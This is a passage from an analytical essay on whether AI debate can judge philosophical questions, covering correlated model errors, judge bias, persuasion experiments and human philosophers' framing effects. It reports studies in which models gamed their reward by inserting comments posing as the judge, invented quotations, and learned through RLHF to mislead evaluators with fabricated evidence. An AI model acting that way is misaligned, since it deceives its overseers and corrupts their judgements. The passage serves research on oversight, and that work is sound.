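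Researchers can also keep the argument the same and change whose interests are at stake. If a debater accepts that a chemical company should pay for harm it could not have foreseen, but rejects the same reasoning about an AI company, the debater should be able to point to a relevant difference. Researchers can repeat old debates after a developer updates its model. A reversed answer without a new argument suggests that the training changed the result.

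Polished writing is a poor guide to which side a debater favors. When Carro and colleagues had another model compare individual arguments, it tended to rate arguments against a debater's usual answer as clearer and more relevant, even though debaters won more often when defending that answer. A debater that concedes equally often on both sides may not be neutral either. Its developer may have trained it to sound balanced on every controversial subject, in which case it would concede just as readily when it was right.

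## Check whether the debaters are independent

Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the parties could have made mistakes separately. If two strangers give the same account of a car accident, each account supports the other, because they would be unlikely to make the same mistake separately. But if one of them read the other's statement first, the second account adds almost no evidence. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its contents were true.

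People who use AI debate rely on agreement in two ways. They may run the same debate many times and count the verdicts. Within a single debate, the judge tends to trust a premise that the opponent doesn't challenge, because a capable opponent would presumably have attacked a weak one. Both kinds of trust are misplaced if the debaters have correlated errors, meaning they tend to make mistakes on the same questions.

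### How many opinions do a thousand copies hold?

Statisticians can convert a group with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent opinions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the size of the group and r is the average correlation between two members' errors. r is 0 if one member's error gives no information about another's, and 1 if they always err together. If each opinion has an error variance of σ², the average of n opinions has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n, and the average of m independent opinions has a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the formula for m. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which applies the formula to families of AI models, credits it to Kish (1965).

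A thousand copies of a model with r = 0.3 count as 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3 independent opinions, while twenty people with r = 0.05 count as 20 / 1.95, or about 10. These correlations are only illustrations, but the table shows how much the number of independent opinions depends on them.

| Average correlation | 2 members | 20 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
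| 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.65 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The effective number of opinions cannot exceed 1 / r, however large the group becomes. At r = 0.3, going from 20 copies to 1,000 raises it only from about 3.0 to 3.3.

Majority votes have a similar limit, because Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that the voters are independent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives what happens when a shared influence pushes all the voters in the same direction. If each voter is right with probability α, and ρ is the correlation between their underlying tendencies to err, the majority's error rate cannot fall below

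Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 60 per cent of the time, with ρ = 0.3, this is about 32 per cent. Even an unlimited number of such voters would produce a correct majority only 68 per cent of the time.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In a public collection of answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, the average across pairs of models was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second public collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random choice.

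Sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points in the first collection and 2 in the second. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they had different developers and designs. Choosing a second debater from a rival company may therefore add less independence than a user expects.

Random choice is an easy standard to beat because a multiple-choice question often has one tempting wrong answer, so even students from different schools would share mistakes. A few shared "errors" may also come from mistakes in the answer key. A comparison with people would be more informative. Kim and colleagues cite one by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

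More recent studies also find high correlations. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and their average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 between models, on measures that limit the influence of outliers. If r in the formula were 0.65, the 15 models would count as about 1.5 independent opinions. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied almost independently around its usual answer, so averaging them reduces that variation but not the error in the usual answer.

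*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. But *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the error correlation in committees of different models was low enough for voting to work in practice. Whether voting helps therefore depends on the models and the task.

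Averages over pairs of models can hide cases where every model fails. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently. All three might be wrong together an eighth of the time, as with three coin tosses, but they could also be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this joint failure directly in 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), about two and a half times the rate that the correlations between pairs predicted. The exact ratio is uncertain because the result comes from a company preprint and rests on only those 17 problems.

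These tests had correct answers, which philosophical questions usually lack. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They had 25 models answer each of 100 requests 50 times, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired answers mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river.

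Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the random pairs answered different requests, so they were bound to look different. Two answers to the same request typically scored about 0.7 for similarity even when they expressed different ideas. Sharing a request therefore accounts for much of the similarity, but not all of it, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did. In new tests on 15 models, 80.5 per cent of answers about time compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither study has a human comparison group.

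Schaeffer and colleagues also asked for more original metaphors. The similarity scores fell, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to at most 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling a debater to "think of an objection nobody has raised" may likewise change its wording more than its ideas.

### What models say on philosophical surveys

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) compared GPT-3.5-turbo with 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100 in an earlier survey about whether science describes reality. The researchers told the model to impersonate each person. They gave it details such as field and years of experience for each physicist, and the person's position in the debate for each philosopher. They chose this old model because it was released before the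 survey was published, so it could not have memorised the results.

One model played all 535 people, and its average ratings were close to theirs, differing by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. But its characters disagreed with each other much less than the real people did. The standard deviations of their ratings were about 15 points smaller for physicists and 12 for philosophers. On many statements, the people's ratings were clustered at one end of the scale or spread evenly across it, while the model's formed a bell shape. Its characters also contradicted themselves less than the real people did.

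The PhilPapers questions produced a similar result. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt asked models to predict individual philosophers' answers. The real answers had a variance of 0.071, while the models' predictions had variances between 0.020 and 0.040. The models also relied on stereotypes. On average, they predicted that specialists in the philosophy of biology would be 43 percentage points more likely than others to think that a person is essentially a biological organism. The real difference was 11 points and was not statistically significant.

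These studies suggest that a debater told to argue as a physicalist would may produce the textbook version of physicalism and overlook the unusual versions that some physicalists hold. They do not directly measure what a debater would miss, because impersonating philosophers is different from arguing well.

Tests that ask models for their own answers are mostly informal. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* asked five older models how they would answer "if you had opinions". DeepSeek-R1 answered that zombies are conceivable but impossible, the most popular answer among philosophers. Based on two prompts, *The AIs seem like EAs* suggests that recent models from several developers partly share the outlook of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Two prompts are very little evidence, and a commenter wondered whether the phrase "morally speaking"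 had influenced the answers.

Even if all the leading models gave the same answer, their agreement might only reflect similar training data. Suppose several companies train models on much the same philosophical writing, and each model gives the most common answer in it. All of them would then answer that zombies are conceivable but impossible. They would agree unanimously on a view that only 37 per cent of philosophers in the leading departments held in 2020, without having found any new reason to believe it.

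### Why debate has trouble with correlated evidence

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making AI safe. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute and include Irving, who first proposed AI debate. They worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and where human judgement is systematically flawed. Many philosophical questions have both problems.

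The paper argues that agents' work may be more correlated than people's. Agents can share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and a training process. If they were all trained with the same reward model, a program that scores answers during training, they will inherit its biases. People also share biases, and both human and AI researchers can depend on the same methods and assumptions, but agents would have these additional sources of correlation. The paper bases this part of its case on likely causes and does not measure how much more correlated the agents' research would be.

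Correlation can make the overall conclusion wrong even when nobody made a mistake in any single piece of work. In the paper's example, ten research reports each suggest that a new system is safe, but all depend on the same theory of how such systems behave. Suppose each report has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong would be one in ten billion if the reports were independent, but it is 10 per cent if the only doubt is about the shared theory.

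Bowkis and colleagues say that debate has no satisfactory way to deal with this. Debaters break a claim into parts so that the judge can check one part at a time. That works well for a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every part is true. But when each part only makes the conclusion more likely, the judge also needs to know how the parts are related, which checking them one at a time will not reveal.

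Arguments about whether a god exists often share an assumption. An atheist may cite the amount of suffering in the world, the variety of religions and the fact that many sincere people find no evidence of a god. Suppose each of these alone would make atheism four times as likely relative to theism. If a judge starts at even odds and treats the three as independent, the odds of atheism become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. But all three assume that people can tell what a god would want or do. If the second and third add nothing once the judge has accepted the first, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A theist debater would want to point out the shared assumption, but could do so only if they noticed it.

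Prover-estimator debate offers partial protection, because its stability condition means the judge doesn't need to know the correlations. But it works by assuming the worst-case correlations, so it may reject a good argument built from many uncertain considerations that are in fact independent.

### Human philosophers share their sources too

Philosophers read many of the same books, and a few departments train a large share of the profession. Their training seems to influence their opinions, and the canon might have been different if history had gone another way. Nobody has measured r for philosophers, and 0.05 may be much too low. At r = 0.2, 20 philosophers would count as about 4.2 independent opinions, and the 1,785 who completed the 2020 survey would count as just under 5.

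But the disagreement that makes philosophy look unsuccessful also suggests that philosophers are somewhat independent. When they divide among incompatible answers, at most one group can be right, so the others cannot all have made the same mistake. All the groups may still share a false assumption. Their different languages, religions and periods give them some chance of noticing it, whereas two copies of a model lack such differences because their training is identical.

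Another reply is that AI debate does not depend on the debaters having different opinions. The developers assign them opposite sides, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. This is an advantage over asking a thousand copies the same question, because a model that overlooks a flaw when writing an argument may find it when assigned to attack that argument.

The assignment helps only with flaws the model can notice. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of noticing an ordinary flaw each time it looks, and no chance of noticing a flaw in its blind spot. After ten independent attempts, it will have found 99.9 per cent of the ordinary flaws and none of the others. If a fifth of all flaws are in the blind spot, the model will still miss about 20 per cent of the total, however strong its incentive to look.

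Debaters can disagree fiercely and still share a blind spot. Imagine two debaters, trained only on the writings of a society in which nobody questions slavery, arguing over whether an owner may sell a slave's child. One defends the owner's property rights, and the other argues that separating a family is cruel. They attack each other's reasons, but neither suggests that no one may own a person. A judge from the same society would not notice the omission.

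If the question were "Is slavery wrong?", one debater would have to argue that it is, and might find good reasons. Assigning sides therefore helps when the question is about the disputed assumption. The judge depends on a debater to raise any other assumption, which is less likely in self-play because both debaters have the same blind spots.

Using a judge similar to the debaters adds to the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge whether answers from 39 models were correct, without seeing the right answers. They measured the similarity between each judge and each model it judged as agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. All nine judges gave higher scores to more similar models, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked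 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. The study did not involve debates, but it is a reason for caution about Irving and colleagues' suggestion that a trained model should judge most debates.

### Use debaters with different training

The obvious remedy is to choose debaters that different developers trained separately, but this doesn't guarantee independence. In a further comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when their developers were different. A preliminary analysis also suggested that changing a model's architecture, the way its parts are arranged, might not be enough to make its mistakes independent.

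Varied training texts may do more to make debaters independent, because they can supply different assumptions as well as different calculations. A developer could train one debater mainly on English-language analytic philosophy and another on Chinese, Indian or Arabic traditions. But each would have less material to learn from and might argue less well. Chen found that a group of varied models did better than a group of similar models when the two groups were matched in quality. If a debater is much weaker than its opponent, the judge may reject a new objection because the debater defended it badly.

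Developers can also change how they count verdicts. *Hidden Clones* recommends taking a vote within each family of related models and then giving each family one vote. If seven of nine models come from one company, this stops those seven from deciding every result. The method helps only if each family is right more often than not, and it has no advantage over an ordinary vote when the families are the same size.

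Debate may also recover correct answers that a vote discards. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A model that alone has the right answer is outvoted, but in a debate it can explain its reasons. Developers could therefore collect answers from many models before assigning sides, and choose debaters that already disagree. The judge would still have to recognise the better reasons.

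To test two debaters for independence, researchers can give each the same 100 arguments with known flaws and record which flaws each misses. Suppose that each misses 30. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 9 of the same flaws. If both miss 24, the correlation is

r = (0.24 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.71

and the two debaters count as about 1.2 opinions. For a larger group, researchers should also count the flaws that every model misses, since correlations between pairs may not reveal them. A result of zero would not prove that the group has no shared blind spots. If all the models together miss none of 100 flaws, they could still miss about 3 per cent of similar flaws.

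Known flaws may be easier to find than ones philosophers have not yet noticed. For a harder test, researchers could train two models on separate collections of philosophy written before 1963, leaving out Russell's stopped clock example, and have them debate whether knowledge is justified true belief. They could then compare how often this pair and a pair of identical copies produced a counterexample like Gettier's. If the separately trained pair did no better, separate collections from the same period would probably not make debaters independent enough, and researchers would need to try texts from traditions that developed apart.

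## Check whether the winning side is the true side

Separately trained debaters may find a counterexample that identical copies would miss, but the counterexample matters only if the debater who has it wins. A verdict is therefore informative only if the judge usually votes for the true side.

### Philosophers want to persuade people too

Philosophers also need to persuade referees and readers, but they get little feedback, and it comes from people with different standards. Someone who submits three papers a year for 40 years receives about 120 editorial decisions, and many of those depend on originality or style.

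An AI debater can receive thousands of verdicts in training, and its reward depends almost entirely on them. This differs from philosophy only in degree, but it greatly increases optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training selects for whatever earns reward. If the judge tends to miss a certain kind of fault, training will reinforce that fault along with the good arguments.

AI systems can add to the pressure by writing many drafts and choosing the best one. *Artificial Influence* (2023) compares this to choosing the most effective speech from a team of speechwriters. On average, the best of n random drafts is better than n / (n + 1) of the drafts its author could have written. That is 75 per cent for a philosopher who writes three drafts and 94 per cent for a model that writes 16. If the model chooses the draft that the judge is most likely to accept, it will choose the most persuasive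 draft, which may not be the soundest.

Researchers can also instruct debaters to put winning first. When Carro and colleagues tested whether debate helps people judge claims about science and technology, they told the debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective" and forbade them to concede. Philosophers, by contrast, can drop a paper if they stop believing its thesis.

### Does equal skill let the truth decide?

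One prediction is that when two debaters are equally persuasive, their skill cancels out and the side arguing for the truth wins. This follows from Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The rival prediction is that the side with the more appealing position wins. Suppose the repugnant conclusion is true. The debater who defends it is still at a disadvantage against an equally skilled opponent, because the defender must persuade a judge who finds it repellent, while the opponent only has to agree with the judge.

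The Elo system, which ranks chess players, can express both predictions in one formula. Let t be the rating points a debater gains from defending the truth, and a the points that the false answer gains from being more appealing. Between equally skilled debaters,

chance that the true side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((a − t) / 400))

If truth is worth 100 points and the two answers are equally appealing, the true side wins 64 per cent of the time. If the false answer's appeal is worth 200 points, the true side wins only 36 per cent of the time. The debaters' skill cancels out of the formula, which leaves the advantage from truth (t) and the advantage from the false answer's appeal (a). Training can change both, and it makes verdicts more reliable only if t grows faster than a.

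### Experiments with an answer key

Researchers can test these predictions on questions that have known answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Two human debaters who had read the story each defended one of two possible answers before a judge who had not read it. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the participants were competitive debaters from New York University.

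The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has read the story and argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate, which took about two-thirds as many words. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues succeeded with AI debaters on questions from the same collection. Their best debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one another model rated most persuasive. The table shows how often judges in both experiments chose the right answer.

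| Experiment | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | Not tested, but most judges began near even odds | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament between 20 AI debaters of different strengths. The stronger debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, which means t grew faster than a in the formula. AI judges were therefore more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, where no opponent answers the adviser, more persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate.

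The judges' mistakes fit this pattern. In 46 per cent of the wrong debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, 52 per cent of the errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Greater skill would make the first kind of error less common and the second more common.

### When the judge can already read everything

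In both experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. A single genuine quotation could settle a question about the story. Khan and colleagues accept that their results depend on the quotations being verified. Without verification, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported it, and the judge could not find out.

Philosophical disputes are seldom like this. In the case of the couple whose child would have a life barely worth living, the judge knows every fact the debaters know, but no quotation can show whether an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. An experiment in which debate helps judges by giving them missing information is therefore weak evidence that debate can help a judge who has the facts but cannot tell which answer is right.

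*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations, using AI models as judges. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But consultancy is easy to beat, because the adviser is wrong half of the time, and someone deciding whether to use debate needs to know whether the judge would do better alone. When the article was hidden, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than alone, though every judge did best by reading the article. When nothing was hidden, debate added little:

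- GPT-3.5, which was weaker than the debaters, did somewhat better with debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro, also weaker, showed no clear difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, did worse with debate than alone.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, also did worse.

Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference. When the stronger model chose its own answer and chose wrongly, judges noticed far more often if an opponent argued against it, but the opposing arguments also led them to reject some of its right answers. Catching these errors matters for philosophy, where a user may simply ask a model for its answer.

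These models are old, and newer ones may argue better. But a more recent result may explain why debate helps so little when nothing is hidden from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate between models with no special debate training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody knows whether AI debaters meet this condition on the question of free will, because checking would require already knowing the right answer.

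Debate may favor the true side on parts of a philosophical question. If the debaters disagree about what Parfit wrote, a quotation can supply the fact the judge lacks and settle the matter, as quotations did in the experiments with stories. If they disagree about whether his conclusion follows from his premises, a stronger reasoner can show the judge the missing step. The experiments offer the least support for debate when the debaters agree on both points and disagree only about whether a premise is true.

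### Persuasion without an opponent

Other experiments show how persuasive AI systems can become when nobody argues against them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. They used questions from the same collection of stories, but this time the human evaluators had the text in front of them. The evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model's answer was right.

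In one version of the experiment, evaluators accepted 41.0 per cent of wrong answers before the model's training and 65.1 per cent afterwards, though the model had barely become more accurate. It had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. Training a similar model to write computer programs made its code harder to read, with fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

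The evaluators were misled even though they had all the information they needed, which makes the result more relevant to philosophy than its subject suggests. But they had a time limit, and the answer key came from people who had read the same stories without one. With more time, the evaluators would probably have corrected many of their mistakes, whereas philosophers still disagree about free will after centuries.

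Political persuasion is closer to philosophy, because people's values affect their answers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models that tried to change the opinions of 76,977 people in Britain on 707 issues. The researchers could not score the political positions as true or false, so they checked the factual claims the models used to support those positions.

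Models persuaded people most when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In another test, models wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. For the open models in the test, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

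The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims. This is mildly encouraging for AI debate, because a debater who stops making false claims may lose little persuasiveness. It also means that we can't infer that a model has become more accurate because it has become more persuasive.

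*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. Four of the debaters were world champions, and the debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. AI moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which reduced its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

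Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when a larger share of its claims were false. If a judge cannot notice false claims unaided, the opposing debater has to point them out, but neither of these political experiments included an opposing debater.

If a rebuttal takes twice as many words as a claim and both debaters have the same word limit, a debater can rebut at most half of its opponent's claims, and rebutting that many leaves no words for its own case. In philosophy, the equivalent of listing many facts might be listing many plausible considerations without examining any of them. Nobody has tested whether that works as well.

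The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. A judge who votes as soon as a debate ends may be voting when its influence is strongest. Asking the same judge again some months later would be an easy way to find out how much of that influence lasts.

### What happens when debaters train on the vote

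Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments but mostly did not train the debaters to produce them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters to win, again on questions about stories, and the judges became more accurate. The harder test is whether training still helps when the judge has all the information.

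In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They trained one version of a Gemini model without an opponent and another through debate.

1. The model writes a solution.
2. In the debate version, the same model, acting as a critic, argues that the solution is wrong.
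3. The judge reads everything and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.

The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to insert comments posing as the judge or the critic. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments.

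With a critic, the judge's votes tracked the truth for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level, while the version without a critic peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined. Training on the answer key produced 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. The gain at the peak is small, but avoiding the decline matters more for philosophy, because developers without an answer key would see only the rising reward and would not know when to stop training.

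This is the best evidence so far that opponents of equal skill can keep each other in check when the judge lacks ability rather than information. But the balance was fragile. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers restored the balance by requiring the critic to write between 50 and 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge without a restriction like this. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the question.

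Training also overrode the debaters' instructions. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critics often did. By the end they rarely conceded anything, because conceding earned no reward. The researchers told the solver, by contrast, to give wrong answers, but it learned to solve the problems correctly, apparently because that was the easier way to win.

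In mathematics, then, being right is often the easiest way to persuade. It is unclear whether that holds in philosophy. Kenton and colleagues (2026) doubt that their result will carry over to subjective questions, where a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones. Even in mathematics the evidence is mixed. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and others in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained to please an AI judge, with no opponent, learned to produce outputs that also exploited other AI judges.

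### What to measure without an answer key

Researchers cannot measure how often the true side wins a debate about free will, but they can measure how much the result depends on who is arguing. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) has each debater argue both sides against the same opponent and averages the results, because some answers are easier to defend than others. The table shows invented results for two debaters, X and Y, on two questions.

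| Question | X wins when arguing yes | X wins when arguing no | X's average | "Yes" wins, whoever argues it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people have free will? | 80% | 70% | 75% | 55% |
| Is the mind physical? | 85% | 25% | 55% | 80% |

On free will, X usually wins whichever side it argues, so a single verdict mainly shows which debater argued better. On the mind, the debaters are nearly equal and "yes" usually wins, perhaps because it is true, because the judge finds it appealing, or because training has made both debaters better at defending it. If X debates a copy of itself, its average is always 50 per cent, so only the last column is informative.

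To separate truth from appeal, researchers need some conclusions that they know are false. Philosophy has more of these than its reputation suggests, because people can disprove some claims about what a theory implies. One plausible but false claim is that the average view of population ethics always prefers adding people with worthwhile lives to adding one person in misery. Simple arithmetic refutes it, as in the earlier case of adding a miserable person to world A.

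Before the debates, researchers would ask similar judges which answers they find more appealing. They would then have equally skilled debaters argue for false conclusions of both kinds. Suppose that the appealing falsehoods win 40 per cent of the time and the unappealing ones win 10 per cent. If appeal helps one group as much as it hurts the other, the Elo formula gives

t − a = 400 × log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 70

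t + a = 400 × log₁₀(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 382

Truth is then worth about 226 points and appeal about 156. With this judge, the true side usually wins, but an appealing false side still has a good chance of winning.

Readers can also use these rates to work out how much a verdict should change their minds. If false conclusions win 20 per cent of the time against an equal opponent, a win multiplies the odds that a conclusion is true by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A reader who thought the conclusion had a 20 per cent chance of being true should raise that to 50 per cent. If false conclusions win 45 per cent of the time, a win multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, and the same reader should go up to about 23 per cent.

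The calculation assumes that false conclusions win as often on the disputed question as in the test. They may win more often on the disputed question, because debaters can show the judge a proof against a test falsehood but not against a false premise about free will. Researchers should therefore treat the measured rate as a likely minimum and repeat the test as training continues. If provably false conclusions win 20 per cent of debates at the start and 35 per cent a month later, the debaters have learned to exploit the judge, even if their arguments look better.

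## Assess the human judge

Training can only teach debaters to exploit weaknesses that the judge has, so if people were excellent judges of philosophical arguments, debaters would find little to exploit. Centuries of disagreement among philosophers give a reason to doubt that they are. If human readers could not tell which of those philosophers' arguments were right, AI debaters would only bring better arguments to the same faulty judge, and improving the debaters would achieve little.

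A simple formula shows how much depends on the judge. Let d be the chance that a debater finds the decisive point, and j the chance that a judge who hears it votes for the right side. If nobody finds the point, the judge guesses. Then

chance of a right verdict = d × j + (1 − d) × 0.5

Suppose human debaters find the decisive point half the time and AI debaters always find it. If j is 90 per cent, switching to AI debaters raises the chance of a right verdict from 70 to 90 per cent. If j is 55 per cent, the chance rises only from 52.5 to 55 per cent.

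We can't infer the value of j from centuries of disagreement. Readers may have failed to recognise the decisive argument, or nobody may have made it, in which case readers could be better judges than they seem. Experiments on how people judge are more direct evidence of j.

### Philosophers as judges

Philosophers ought to be among the best judges of philosophical arguments. Researchers have no answer key for most philosophical questions, but they can check whether philosophers' answers change for reasons that should make no difference. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as the comparison groups'. It also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. After one order, 62 per cent of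 them endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which says that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. After the other order, 46 per cent did.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this in 2015 with *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, an experiment on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged two versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle about killing one person to save five.

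- In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one.
- In Push, someone stops the boxcar by pushing a hiker into its path.
- In Drop, someone stops it by pulling a lever that drops a person into its path.

Everyone saw Switch and one of the other two, and rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when people saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. Only 24 per cent gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, but 45 per cent did when Push came first.

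Ethics specialists showed no sign of being less swayed by the order of the cases than other philosophers. Among 99 philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated their two cases alike was 26 per cent when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. For the other philosophers, it was 42 and 52 per cent. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance.

A change of wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 of them. The other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. When the experimenters described scenarios like this in terms of deaths, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the risky programme, compared with 32 per cent when the description was in terms of lives saved. For non-philosophers the figures were 83 and 43 per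 cent. If one of the programmes is the right choice, philosophers chose it close to half the time, averaged across the two wordings: 55.5 per cent if it is the risky one and 44.5 per cent if it is the other.

Thinking longer did not help either. Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, with instructions to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They took up to twice as long as the rest, but order and wording influenced them just as much.

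One reply to these results is that the changes were rational. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme more attractive in that wording. But then the wording should have had the same effect on the second scenario a person saw, and preferences there were closer to an even split. Another reply is that the two programmes save the same number of people on average, so there may be no right choice, and people with balanced reasons are easily swayed either way. This makes the disease case a harsh test, but it is less reassuring about philosophy, where the questions that remain open are often the ones on which the reasons seem balanced.

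A better reply is that judging a case differs from judging an argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence. Their second experiment also failed to reproduce the effect of case order on which principles philosophers endorsed. About 60 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect whichever case they saw first. Order may therefore affect how philosophers react to a case without changing the principles they accept.

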